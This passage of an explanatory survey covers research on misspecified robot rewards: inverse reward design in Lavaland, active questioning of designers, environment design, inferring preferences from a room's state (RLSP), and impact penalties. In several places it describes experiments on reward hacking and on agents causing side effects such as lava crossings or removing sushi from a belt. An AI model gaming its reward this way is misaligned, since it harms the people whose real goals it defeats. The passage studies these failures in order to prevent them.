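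The other two conditions replace the indicators with 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a multivariate normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the terrain. Alice has values in mind for the target (+1), dirt (+0.1) and grass (−0.2), but forgets that lava might exist. In the raw-observation condition, the designed reward is a linear function of the 50 numbers, fitted to 1,000 sample cells of the three familiar terrains. In the classifier condition, a program first labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the designed reward attaches Alice's values to those labels.

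### Which conditions went well

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present their results in bar charts without stating the values in the text. With ready-made indicators, the robots that ran the inference touched lava less often than the literal robot in both the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions. The researchers describe the avoidance as reliable in these simple problems. The same method therefore helped with two consequences of a misspecified reward, and nobody had to tell the robot which one it was facing.

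The literal robot didn't always hit the lava. In the thesis, the vertical axis for these two conditions stops at 40% of runs, which is roughly what we'd expect with so little lava on the map. If the lava cells were scattered at random, a ten-cell route chosen without regard to lava would touch at least one about 40% of the time, and less often if the lava were clumped together.

The results with raw observations were much like those with indicators. This is the most encouraging finding, because the robot had no lava feature and the designer had not provided for one. Values for three terrains leave the 50 weights mostly undetermined, so many sets of weights give nearly the same values to dirt, grass and target but different values to lava. A cautious robot plans for the sets that make lava bad.

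All the robots did worse with classifier features. The classifier has no label for lava, so it labels each lava cell as dirt, grass or target. If it labels even one as a target, the literal robot sees a reward there ten times that of dirt. With five lava cells on a map and a 10% chance of mistaking each for a target, the classifier has a 41% chance of mistaking at least one.

The robots that ran the inference considered only reward functions that were linear in the 50 numbers, but the training behaviour they had to explain came from a reward based on a classifier's labels, which aren't a linear function of its inputs. The robots had to find a linear reward that roughly reproduced the behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about it. With raw observations, finding the linear reward was much easier because the designed reward was already linear.

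The classifier condition is also the closest to the story of Alice and her terrain detector, so the method had the most trouble with the kind of reward function the researchers imagined an engineer writing.

### How the set-up favoured the method

Before running the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared six versions of the planner, pairing each of the two worst-case rules with each of the three reference points. Planners using the per-step rule touched lava substantially less often than those using the per-path rule. They suspected the small samples caused this difference, in the way the lava and ice example illustrates. Among the reference points, the training feature counts worked best.

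They made this comparison on the side-effect and reward-hacking tasks, which they used again in the main experiment. Choosing a planner because it does well on a task, then testing it on the same kind of task, tends to overstate its performance. The results with raw observations and classifier features are less open to this criticism because those features were not used to choose the planner, although the terrain and map layouts were similar.

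Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the winning reference point did well because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a path similar to one it might have taken in training. They expected the best reference point to depend on the situation. A robot in a very different environment might find no such path.

The main experiment also did not separate the effects of inference and caution, because the literal robot had neither and the others had both. A robot that ran the inference and planned for the average reward would have shown how much the inference contributed, and a cautious robot that began with the same prior but ignored Alice's reward would have shown the effect of caution. Based on the worked example, we expect the robot planning for the average to do little better than the literal robot in the side-effect condition, but to gain something from the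 inference in the reward-hacking condition.

Detours were also usually short, because lava covered only 5% of the map. The worst-case rule doesn't limit detours in proportion to the likely danger. In the worked example, the robot would walk over as many as 101 dirt cells to avoid one lava cell, and if the prior had allowed for a weight of −100, it would walk over as many as 1,001. The share of runs that touch lava doesn't measure the drawbacks of such caution, since a robot that never left its starting cell would get a perfect score.

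No one designed a reward function by hand for these robots. With ready-made indicators, the researchers picked the designed reward at random, and in the other conditions they derived it from the three fixed values. In the reviews published by NIPS (2017), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer called the environments "simple toy MDPs" and wanted to see a real-world problem with a reward obtained from a person. Another noted that the researchers had built the test problems specifically for inverse reward design and had chosen a risk-averse planner. The same reviewer asked what the error bars represented, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't explain them in the published caption.

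These limitations matter a great deal for estimating how often the mechanism would prevent accidents elsewhere, but less if we read Lavaland as a demonstration that the mechanism can work.

### The unfamiliar pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the objection that their own risk-averse robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. For example, it will walk around a giant pot of gold that Alice never mentioned.

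If the lava cell in the worked example were gold worth +10, the robot's beliefs would be the same, because the designed reward gives no information about either gold or lava. The robot would still take the detour. The detour scores −0.6 in both cases, while the direct route scores −10.2 through lava and 9.8 through gold. Avoidance therefore gains 9.6 when the cell is lava and loses 10.4 when it is gold, so whether it helps overall depends on how often the world contains lava rather than gold. The experiments can't test whether it does, because every unfamiliar cell in Lavaland is bad.

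If we try to fix this by having the robot count missed gold as a loss, just like real damage, we bring back the accident that caution was supposed to prevent. The reference point based on Z(w) does something close to this, since it compares each path with the available alternatives. The route through the lava falls 9.6 short of the alternative if lava is worth −10, while the route around it falls 10.4 short if lava is worth +10. The detour now has the larger worst-case shortfall, so the robot drives through the lava.

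Later planners make the degree of caution adjustable. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), a method for learning from demonstrations, combines the average reward with conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. In the worked example, with that fraction set to a third, a robot that weighted the two equally would score the lava route at −5.2. It would still go around, but would accept a detour of at most 51 dirt cells instead of 101. It would drive through the lava only if the average had more than 96% of the weight. The paper reports that the method performs better overall than planners that consider only the worst case or only the average. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to continuous movement and to environments whose workings the agent doesn't know in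 advance.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) instead penalises a state or path when its reward varies widely across the sampled weights. This may make the robot even more likely to avoid gold. Suppose an unfamiliar object could be worth 0, 10 or 20. A worst-case planner would go straight through it, because it can't do any harm and that route is shorter. But its value is as uncertain as lava's, so a robot with a strong enough penalty on variance would go around it.

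An adjustable planner can change how far a robot will go to avoid something unfamiliar, but it can't identify which unfamiliar things are worth avoiding. If the robot has the same beliefs about gold and lava, any rule based on those beliefs will treat them the same. The robot needs more evidence about what Alice wants, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking her follow-up questions would be key to getting it.

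## Learning more from the designer: several environments and chosen questions

A robot that knows only one reward, designed for one environment, has little evidence about what Alice wants. She could give it more by designing rewards for several environments or by answering questions about rewards the robot chooses. Both approaches reuse the formula from inverse reward design, in which a designed reward is more likely the more true reward its resulting behaviour earns.

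### A separate reward for each environment

Engineers usually look for one set of weights that works in all their training environments. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan call this joint design in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. They say it can be frustrating, because a change that fixes the behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. They propose independent design instead, in which Alice writes a separate reward function for each environment and a program combines them.

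The program can't simply average the weights. Suppose Alice gives dirt −1 and grass −2 in one environment, then grass −1 and gravel −3 in another. She hasn't started to dislike grass less; she has only used a different scale. The program avoids this problem by considering only the behaviour that each reward function produces in its own environment. It multiplies the likelihoods together:

P(w | all designed rewards) ∝ P(w) × ∏ᵢ exp(β × w · φ̃ᵢ) / Zᵢ(w)

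Here φ̃ᵢ denotes the feature counts of the path that the i-th reward function produces in the i-th environment, and Zᵢ(w) is the normalising constant for that environment. The robot then plans with the average of the resulting weights, without a worst-case rule.

In the earlier grass example, one designed reward raised the probability that Alice dislikes grass from 0.50 to 0.67. If she faces the same choice in a second environment and again writes a reward that avoids the grass, the probability rises to 0.81. This calculation multiplies the two likelihoods, which is valid only if her errors in the two environments are independent. A flower bed that the robot has no feature for, as in the earlier example, could mislead the robot in the same way both times.

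### How people did with the two methods

To compare the two methods, Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them set the weights with sliders. Each of the five gridworlds contained only some of the five terrains. The researchers showed participants the path that a hidden true reward would produce and asked them to reproduce it. Everyone tried independent design first and joint design second, so any benefit from practice went to joint design.

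The researchers then tested the results on 100 new grids and measured regret, the amount of true reward the robot loses compared with the best possible path. Independent design took significantly less time than joint design and led to significantly lower regret. Participants also rated it easier to use, with an average rating of 5.49 against 2.35.

Another 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table, with similar results. Across the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret.

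Independent design might have done better only because it came with a step that inferred the true reward. To check this, Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to the jointly designed rewards. This lowered the regret from joint design, but independent design still did better. The check also showed the inference helping with rewards written by people and without cautious planning, which the Lavaland experiments had not shown.

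In follow-up studies on the grids, the advantage was clearest when each grid contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two, the trade-offs are trivial, and with all five, Alice has to balance them all at once, as in joint design. The saving in time was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

Ratner and colleagues also varied how many reward functions would produce the desired path. When more of them did, people designed a reward faster, but the robot learned less from their choice, so its regret on new grids was higher. Environments that are easier to design for may therefore be less informative.

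These studies leave out a large part of the designer's job. The participants could see the path they were supposed to produce, so they didn't have to decide what they wanted or notice that they had forgotten something.

### Asking about second-best behaviour

Even a perfect designer's reward function reveals only which behaviour she thinks is best in the training environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, gives the example of a program that buys plane tickets. Alice likes cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. At first she penalises only price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the program picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, and she considers the job finished. But she forgot to penalise overnight flights, so on its next search the program buys one that she would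 have paid to avoid.

This table lists three flights that match the story. The last three columns show their scores under different reward functions. The penalty is 5 for a stop and 3 for an overnight flight, wherever the function includes them.

| Flight | Alice's true reward | Price only | Price and stops | Price and overnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6, one stop, overnight | −14 | −6 | −11 | −9 |
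| $7, nonstop, overnight | −10 | −7 | −7 | −10 |
| $8, one stop, daytime | −13 | −8 | −13 | −8 |

Alice's finished reward function, "price and stops", leads to the $7 flight. That flight is the best for her if her true penalty for flying overnight is anything below 6, so the program can't learn where in that range the penalty lies, even if she designs the reward many times.

Suppose the program lets her choose only between "price only", which leads to the $6 flight, and "price and overnight", which leads to the $8 flight. Neither leads to the $7 flight, so she has to choose between two flights she would normally reject. She picks "price and overnight" because the $8 flight scores −13 for her and the $6 flight scores −14. The program can then infer that her overnight penalty is more than the $2 difference in price, which narrows the range from 0–6 to 2–6.

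Restricting her options therefore gives the program information that it couldn't get by letting her choose freely. If she chooses freely among three flights, she reveals only her favourite, so there are three possible answers. Asking her to compare them two at a time can reveal her full ranking, and there are six possible rankings. With ten flights, there are ten possible favourites but more than 3.6 million rankings.

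### Choosing the question

The program in Mindermann and colleagues' method asks the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for an outcome that is certain. The first term is high when the program can't predict Alice's answer. The second term, which is subtracted, is the uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew her true reward, because she answers noisily.

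In the flight example, suppose every overnight penalty between 0 and 6 is equally likely and Alice never makes mistakes. There is a two-thirds chance that she prefers the $8 flight to the $6 one, so asking her to compare them provides an average of 0.92 bits of information. If her penalty for stops is already known, asking her to compare the $6 and $7 flights provides no information, since the program can predict her answer. A question whose two options lead to the same flight also provides no information, even though her answer is unpredictable, because she would choose at random.

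Mindermann and colleagues designed two types of question:

- A discrete query offers a small set of complete reward functions. Finding the best five in a pool of 100 would mean checking about 75 million sets, so the program builds the set up one function at a time, which takes roughly 500 checks.
- A feature query asks Alice to set one or a few weights herself, with a slider for example, while the program fixes the others. It might fix the weights on price and stops and ask her for the overnight penalty.

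### The Chilly World and flight tests

The researchers tested the method in two simulated settings. Chilly World is a ten-by-ten grid with random walls and 20 objects, some "hot" and worth approaching, others "cold" and best avoided. Its 20 features are based on the robot's distance from each object. In the other setting, a program chooses one of 100 flights, each described by 20 random numbers. In both, the program asked up to 20 questions about a single training environment. The researchers then measured its regret in 100 random test environments, where it again planned with the average weights.

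Most of the experiments used a million candidate true rewards, but Mindermann and colleagues used 10,000 to compare small queries with ordinary inverse reward design, where Alice can choose any reward function. Ordinary inverse reward design did better at first, because a free choice quickly reveals the best behaviour in training. Small queries overtook it after about five questions, even though the researchers chose them at random and repeated the ordinary method 20 times. Choosing the questions for information gain lowered regret considerably further.

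Another test used true rewards that depended on combinations of features, while the questions still offered only simple weighted sums. The program could learn the more complicated rewards from Alice's choices if its candidates included them. If its candidates were all simple weighted sums, it ended up with little uncertainty but still did badly in the test environments.

A simulated Alice, not a person, answered these questions, using exactly the formula the program assumed, with the same value of β. The researchers also assumed that comparing many reward functions is no harder than comparing a few, which they call unrealistic. Real designers may struggle even with small sets. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses a modified version of the hungry-thirsty grid, where earlier research found that reinforcement-learning practitioners have trouble designing rewards.

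### Features missing from training

Mindermann and colleagues concede that their method can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, such as lava. Asking Alice questions doesn't help, because every option she could choose would still lead to a path without lava. The researchers suggest choosing the environments as well as the questions.

A robot can learn a lot from a single well-chosen map. Suppose the training map has the two routes from the previous section, one over two dirt cells and a lava cell, the other over six dirt cells. Alice writes a reward function that sends the robot around the lava. If β is 1 and her only options are one reward function for each route, the probability that lava is worth −10 rises from 0.33 to 0.71, and the probability that it is worth +10 falls to almost zero. Lava's average weight drops from 0 to about −7.1, so even a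 robot that plans for the average will go around the lava.

If the cell on the same map held the unfamiliar pot of gold, Alice would send the robot through it. The average weight would then rise to about +6.3, so the robot would no longer have to treat gold like lava.

But someone still has to think of putting lava on the map, a step that a program by He and Dragan partly automates. It searches a large set of development environments for the one where a new reward function from the designer would be most informative. The designer sees how her current reward function behaves there and revises it, either for that environment alone or for all the environments so far. If she realises that a feature is missing, she can add it, and the program reinterprets all her earlier reward functions with the new feature included.

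He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car merging past other vehicles and traffic cones. Fourteen robotics experts from their own institution each revised reward functions over four rounds. Since nobody knew the experts' true rewards, the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding or leaving the road. Reward functions designed with the environments the program chose led to fewer violations than those designed with random environments or the most crowded ones. In some of the most useful environments, the car narrowly missed an obstacle, which broke none of the seven rules.

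The search can only find environments in the development set, and He and Dragan warn that a robot deployed somewhere very different may fail in ways nobody anticipated. The program also looks only for environments that would reduce its uncertainty about the weights it already has. If it has no feature for lava, it has no weight for lava either, so it would show Alice a map with lava only by luck or for some other reason.

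The robot can also learn from environments it encounters after deployment. In Liampas's *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, the robot collects these environments in batches and asks about each one, planning cautiously in the meantime. In one simulation on 12-by-12 grids, each new batch introduced features that had been zero in all earlier ones. The robot reached near-optimal behaviour after about 40 simulated answers, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. This suggests that learning new features needn't take many more answers, although the robot's list of features already included all of them.

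Amin and colleagues analyse a similar situation, in which the agent cannot choose its tasks. A person checks the agent's plan for each task and demonstrates the right behaviour if the plan is too far from the best. Amin and colleagues prove that, with d unknown weights and a tolerance of ε, the agent makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, even if an opponent chooses the tasks. The person's checks protect a robot from lava only if they happen before the robot sets off.

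An agent can also choose environments by expected loss of reward instead of information gain. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) picks the environment where even the best plan under the agent's current beliefs is expected to lose the most. This avoids wasting a person's time on uncertainty that would never affect behaviour, such as the value of a cell that no sensible route crosses. In one example, an expert walks through mazes with three goal squares and some lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always goes to the nearest goal, so the agent never learns about the others. After demonstrations in three mazes that it chose itself, the agent had located all three goals and most of the lava.

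### Questions for real people

Recent experiments with people mostly ask them to compare paths instead of reward functions. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) draws several sets of weights from the robot's current beliefs, finds a good path for each, and shows a person the most informative pair of paths. It also redesigns the environment, for example by changing the surface of a road. Without this step, the robot learned more slowly or ended up less accurate in all three test settings in simulation.

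Tung and colleagues then had 25 people answer six questions per task. In a delivery task where the robot was supposed to avoid asphalt, the median correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.78. It was 0.57 when the robot showed random paths in random environments and 0.38 when it used only one environment. The researchers had told the participants about the asphalt, so the study shows that well-chosen environments help people communicate a preference they already know, but doesn't test whether they help people notice one they had forgotten.

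A zero in Alice's reward function could mean that she doesn't care about a feature or that she never thought about it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) try to separate these cases when a robot learns from demonstrations. Their program sorts a given list of features into those the person taught well, those they neglected and those that don't matter for the task, using a language model to identify the last group. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero, and starts over on the neglected ones. It then asks about the neglected features and tells the person to focus on them.

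In simulation, resetting the robot's beliefs in this way improved performance after five questions by an average of 13.0% over a standard method. If the program mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it threw away good information and did worse until further answers made up for it. In a study with 12 people, both the reset and the explanations improved the learned rewards, but the researchers told the program which features were neglected. Some participants disliked concentrating on one feature because they wanted to balance it against the others.

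Merker and colleagues also compared the effort of answering questions with the effort reported by a separate group of 12 people who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand was much lower for questions, averaging 3.8 against 31.7. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, was not statistically significant.

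## Treating the state of the world as evidence: simulating the past

Designing rewards and answering questions both take up Alice's time. Shah and colleagues looked for evidence that takes no extra time from her. By the time a household robot arrives, people have been living in the house for years and arranged it to suit themselves. If a vase is still intact in the middle of a busy hallway, someone has probably been taking care not to knock it over.

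The approach also covers a case that inverse reward design misses. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that inverse reward design assumes the written reward is correct in the environment it was meant for. It therefore can't help when the reward is already wrong there, for example if Alice writes a reward for this room and forgets the vase.

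### What effort reveals

Jeon and colleagues give the example of a goal that people can reach by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people must have been choosing the path, and a robot can infer that it should keep off the carpet too, even though it never saw anyone walk by.

Some features of a room are more informative about Alice's preferences than others, which Shah and Krasheninnikov explain in terms of effort. Keeping a vase intact takes some care, which Alice wouldn't bother with under most of the reward functions she might have, so an intact vase narrows down which one she has. A vase gathers dust whatever she wants, so dust is weak evidence of her preferences.

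People seem to reason like this from an early age. *What happened here?* found that children readily reconstruct someone's actions from indirect evidence, and hypothesised that they can also do so when traces are conspicuously missing, as they are when the robot sees a clean carpet.

### Inferring a reward from a single state

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning needs demonstrations, or at least the sequence of states a person passed through. In what Shah and colleagues call inverse reinforcement learning from a single state, the robot sees only the last state of the sequence. It knows everything about the environment except the reward. It assumes that Alice began acting at time −T, before the robot arrived at time 0. It has to infer her reward weights w from s₀, the state at time 0.

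There are far too many possible reward functions for the robot to simulate what Alice would have done with each one and keep those that lead to a room like this one. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) instead looks for the reward weights that make the observed room most probable.

RLSP assumes that Alice is noisily rational at every step:

π(a | s, w) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) is the reward of the current state plus the average value of the states that action a may lead to. V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the actions available in s, and it makes the action probabilities sum to one. Both depend on w and the number of steps remaining.

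Because V adds up the options, a turn that leads to two good routes has a higher value than a turn that leads to one. If three routes are equally good, Alice takes each a third of the time, regardless of how the junctions are laid out. RLSP therefore avoids the mistake of the rival model in the taxi research, which assigned a higher probability to one of three equal routes because of where the roads divided.

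The probability of a complete past is the product of its steps:

P(past | w) = P(first state) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, w) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The last factor describes how the world responds to an action. The robot doesn't know which past occurred, so it adds up all the ones that end in the room it sees:

P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(past | w), over every past that ends in s₀

### Three routes and a vase

Suppose Alice can reach her goal by three equally long routes, one of which breaks a vase. Let w now stand for the single weight on breaking the vase, counted once if it breaks. (In RLSP itself, a broken vase counts again at every later step.) Everything else about the three routes is equal and cancels out, which leaves the two safe routes with a factor of 1 each and the third with exp(w). The chance that the vase is intact after one trip is therefore:

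P(intact | w) = 2 / (2 + exp(w))

The table compares an Alice who dislikes breaking the vase, one who doesn't care and one who enjoys it, with equal priors.

| Weight w | Chance of an intact vase | Prior | Posterior after one trip | Posterior after five trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| +2 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.12 | less than 0.001 |

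If the vase is intact after one trip, that is mainly evidence against Alice enjoying breaking things. It is much weaker evidence about whether she dislikes breaking the vase or doesn't care, because someone who doesn't care will still miss it two times out of three. If it is intact after five separate trips, luck is a less likely explanation, and the probability that she dislikes breaking it rises to about 0.85. The robot doesn't have to watch the trips, but it needs to know roughly how many there were.

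In the lava example, the average weight stayed at zero after the inference, so only a cautious planner avoided the lava. Here the average weight on breaking the vase falls from 0 to −0.8 after one trip and to −1.7 after five, so a robot that plans for the average will make a short detour around the vase without added caution.

An intact vase is stronger evidence if Alice had something to gain by breaking it. If the route through the vase is a shortcut worth two extra points, the probability that she dislikes breaking it is 0.73 after one trip with the vase intact, instead of 0.52, because taking a safe route now means giving up those points.

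The intact vase is weaker evidence if she was unlikely to hit it anyway. With 99 safe routes and one that breaks the vase, the three posteriors after one trip are 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. If no route comes near the vase, it stays intact whatever she wants, and the posterior equals the prior.

Jeon and colleagues suggest a variant in which Alice in effect chooses the final state. The robot scores each possible state by the average reward of the paths that lead to it, then applies the usual exponential to those scores. In the example, the chance of an intact vase becomes 1 / (1 + exp(w)), which doesn't depend on the number of safe routes. After one trip, the probability that Alice dislikes breaking the vase is 0.59, whether there are two safe routes or 99. This seems wrong for a vase in an out-of-the-way corner, because Alice may never have gone there. RLSP allows for that by summing over pasts.

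### Climbing the gradient

A real problem has several weights, each of which can take any value, so a table of three candidates isn't enough. RLSP starts with some set of weights and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that most increases the logarithm of P(s₀ | w). That direction is the gradient:

∇ ln P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(past | s₀, w) × ∇ ln P(past | w)

The first factor is the probability of a particular past, given the room and the current weights. The second is the adjustment that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would make given Alice's behavior in that past. RLSP thus treats every possible past as a demonstration and counts the likelier ones more heavily.

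The adjustment for one past is a sum over its steps:

∇ ln P(past | w) = Σₜ [φ(sₜ) + E(Fₜ₊₁(s′)) − Fₜ(sₜ)]

Here φ(sₜ) is the list of features at time t, Fₜ(s) is the list of feature counts Alice can expect to collect from state s until time 0, and E averages over the states s′ that her action might lead to. Each bracket is the total she can expect once she has chosen an action, minus the total she could expect before choosing. If her action makes a broken vase less likely than before, the weight on broken vases goes down. Averaging over s′ matters when outcomes are random, because Alice chose the action without knowing how it would turn out and shouldn't get credit for good luck.

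In the three-route example with w at 0, Alice has a one-in-three chance of breaking the vase. In every past that fits the room, she chose a safe route, so the chance given the room is zero. The gradient is the difference, 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. At w = −2 it is about −0.06. It moves closer to zero as w falls but never reaches it, because a stronger dislike of breaking the vase would always explain the intact vase slightly better.

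In Shah and colleagues' experiments, a bell-shaped prior centred on zero stops the weight from falling forever. The intact vase makes the weight in the example negative, but its size depends heavily on the prior. With a standard deviation of 1, the weight settles at about −0.28 after one trip and −0.87 after five. With a standard deviation of 3, it settles at about −1.19 after a single trip.

RLSP also returns only one set of weights, with no measure of uncertainty. Shah and colleagues describe another algorithm that samples from the whole posterior, which would let an agent plan cautiously or ask Alice about the weights it is unsure of. The second algorithm was slower and noisier in initial experiments, so they didn't test it further.

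### Dynamic programming

Even a short past could have happened in an enormous number of ways. If Alice has five possible actions (four moves and staying put) and has been acting for 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences of actions. RLSP avoids listing them by using dynamic programming, which solves a long problem one step at a time and stores the intermediate results. If two pasts bring Alice to the same state at the same time, she has the same possible futures after both, so the program can merge them and keep a single total.

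The program first works backwards from time 0, computing how Alice would act in each state and what features she would expect to collect from there. It then works forwards from time −T, computing the probability that she is in each state at each step and adding up the contributions to the gradient. Finally, it takes the total for s₀ and divides it by the probability of s₀. On the ten-by-ten grid with one vase, a sweep covers 200 states, five actions and 20 steps, or 20,000 combinations. The program repeats both sweeps each time it adjusts the weights.

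### What the robot has to know already

To simulate Alice's past, the robot must know the dynamics, meaning what each action does in each state. Shah and colleagues say that without them it is hard to tell whether people caused a feature of the room or it would have been there anyway. Suppose the vase in the example is sturdy and breaks only one time in ten when Alice takes the route past it. After one trip with the vase intact, the three posteriors are 0.335, 0.333 and 0.332, so the robot has learned almost nothing. If it wrongly believed that the vase always breaks, it would still arrive at 0.52, 0.37 and 0.12.

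A robot can't learn the dynamics of its environment, such as how vases break, from a single snapshot. In the gridworlds, the researchers gave it the full dynamics. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest that a robot could instead learn them while acting and revise its inferences about the past.

They also chose the features by hand, including one that counts broken vases. This feature lets the robot apply what it learns in one situation to others. If every state had its own weight instead, the easiest way to explain the room would be to put a high weight on s₀ itself. The robot would conclude that Alice likes the room exactly as it is, including where she is standing, and would have no particular reason to avoid breaking the vase once anything else had changed. A later version of the method learns its features from data.

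The robot must also make assumptions about how long Alice has been acting, where she began and how good she is at getting what she wants. If she moved in last week, for example, she may not have arranged much yet. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) call the usual assumption that a person acts nearly optimally "a big limitation" when that person is still learning.

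### Adding the inferred reward to the task

Alice still wants the robot to do something, so it has to combine what it inferred from the room with the reward she wrote. Shah and colleagues add the two:

final weights = inferred weights + λ × designed weights

The parameter λ sets the weight on the task reward. If avoiding the vase lowers the task reward by 0.5 and the inferred weight on breaking it is −0.28, the robot will go around the vase only if λ is below about 0.55.

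The two rewards tend to conflict. RLSP assumes that Alice was steering towards s₀, so the inferred reward usually rates s₀ very highly and favours leaving everything alone. But Alice wrote the designed reward because she wanted something to change. In Shah and Krasheninnikov's example of a messy room, the inferred reward won't favour tidiness even if Alice has just asked for it.

Shah and colleagues also considered a seemingly more principled way to combine the evidence, which is to centre the prior on the designed reward. This would assume that Alice's past behaviour probably served the same reward she is now giving the robot, but she might not need the robot if it had.

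The inferred reward mixes Alice's own errands with her standing preferences about the house, so a robot on its way to the purple door may also be rewarded for moving towards the black door, where Alice was going. A better solution might separate the two. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest studying several people with different errands, or one person whose errands change. The robot should probably respect the preferences that stay constant, such as an aversion to broken vases.

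### Penalties on change

If the room is already much as Alice wants it, a robot could try not to change it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes this as a rough approximation to the part of the true reward that concerns the surroundings rather than the task. A penalty for changing the room needs no model of what Alice wants or how she behaves.

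The simplest version penalises the robot at each step in proportion to the distance between the current features and those of the starting state, s₀. It penalises breaking a vase, which changes the count of broken vases, but also any other change in the features.

Relative reachability, proposed by Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, penalises the loss of options. It compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing:

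penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

The sum runs over all N states, and R(x, s) measures how easily the robot can get from x to s. In the simplest case, R is 1 if the robot can get there and 0 if it can't. On the grid with one vase, breaking it makes 100 of the 200 states permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. With five vases, the penalty is also 0.5 for breaking one, and 0.97 for breaking all five. The penalty grows with the damage, but each further vase adds half as much as the one before.

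This sensitivity to the amount of damage mattered on the grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. Krakovna and colleagues first tried a cruder penalty, based only on whether the robot could get back to the baseline. Whichever way the robot pushed the box, it couldn't get back, because even after returning the box it would be standing on the wrong side. The penalty was the same both ways, and the robot pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability it took the detour, because a box in a corner rules out more future states.

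The choice of baseline can also cause problems. In another gridworld by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. When they combined relative reachability with the starting state as the baseline, the robot took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would be an irreversible change. Using a world in which the robot does nothing as the baseline solves this, because the person eats the sushi there too. They expected RLSP to interfere in the same way, since it also relies on the starting state. But RLSP simulates changes that happen without Alice, so it need not treat everything in s₀ as something she wants preserved.

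The larger difficulty, as with the robot sent for coffee, is that these penalties also apply to changes Alice wants. Krakovna and colleagues compare breaking the vase with breaking eggs to make an omelette. They scale the penalty so that it outweighs the few steps saved by walking through the vase but not the large reward for an omelette. This works if wanted changes always come with large rewards, but the penalty can't distinguish an egg from a vase. RLSP could in principle, because a kitchen with eggshells in the bin and a whole vase on the table suggests that Alice minds breaking vases but not eggs.

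Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where rescaling the penalty doesn't help. The controller is rewarded for output and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions release harmless oxygen and others release poisons, so the controller may choose a small amount of mostly toxic waste over a larger amount of harmless waste. Raising the penalty eventually shuts down the plant, and lowering it leaves the choice between poison and oxygen to chance. The designer could weight each substance by how harmful it is, but would then be writing the detailed reward function that the penalty was meant to replace.

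Still, a penalty on change protects some things that RLSP can't learn about, such as a vase that none of Alice's routes pass. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People want it there, but human activity doesn't explain its presence, so a robot that simulated the human past would find no sign that anyone cared about it.

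## What the vase, train, apple and battery rooms showed

Shah and colleagues built five small rooms to compare RLSP with penalties on change. The inferred reward usually favours the room as it is, so a robot that pursued only that reward would often stand still. To make the test informative, the researchers gave the robot an errand in every room but one. They also chose a true reward, the state in which Alice started and the later state in which the robot arrived. In all but one of the tests, the designed reward left out part of the true one.

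### Four agents in five rooms

Four agents faced each room:

- The literal agent maximises the designed reward as written.
- The deviation agent also loses reward in proportion to the distance between the current features and those it found on arrival.
- The reachability agent loses reward for every state it can no longer reach but could have reached if it had done nothing.
- The RLSP agent adds the inferred reward to the designed one.

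In the main comparison, the RLSP agent knew exactly where Alice had started. For every agent except the literal one, the researchers tuned the weight of the designed reward relative to the penalty or the inferred reward. The table shows which agents behaved as Alice would have wanted. The battery room appears twice because the researchers tried two designed rewards there.

| Room | Literal | Deviation | Reachability | RLSP |
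|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Toy train | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Apple collection | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Batteries, easy | pass | partial | partial | pass |
| Batteries, hard | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Far-away vase | fail | pass | pass | fail |

The reachability agent was a strong agent to compare against. Shah and colleagues used the version of relative reachability that takes inaction as its baseline and ignores how long a state takes to reach. When Krakovna and colleagues compared many versions on their own gridworlds, this was among the few that did well on all of them.

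### The vase and the toy train

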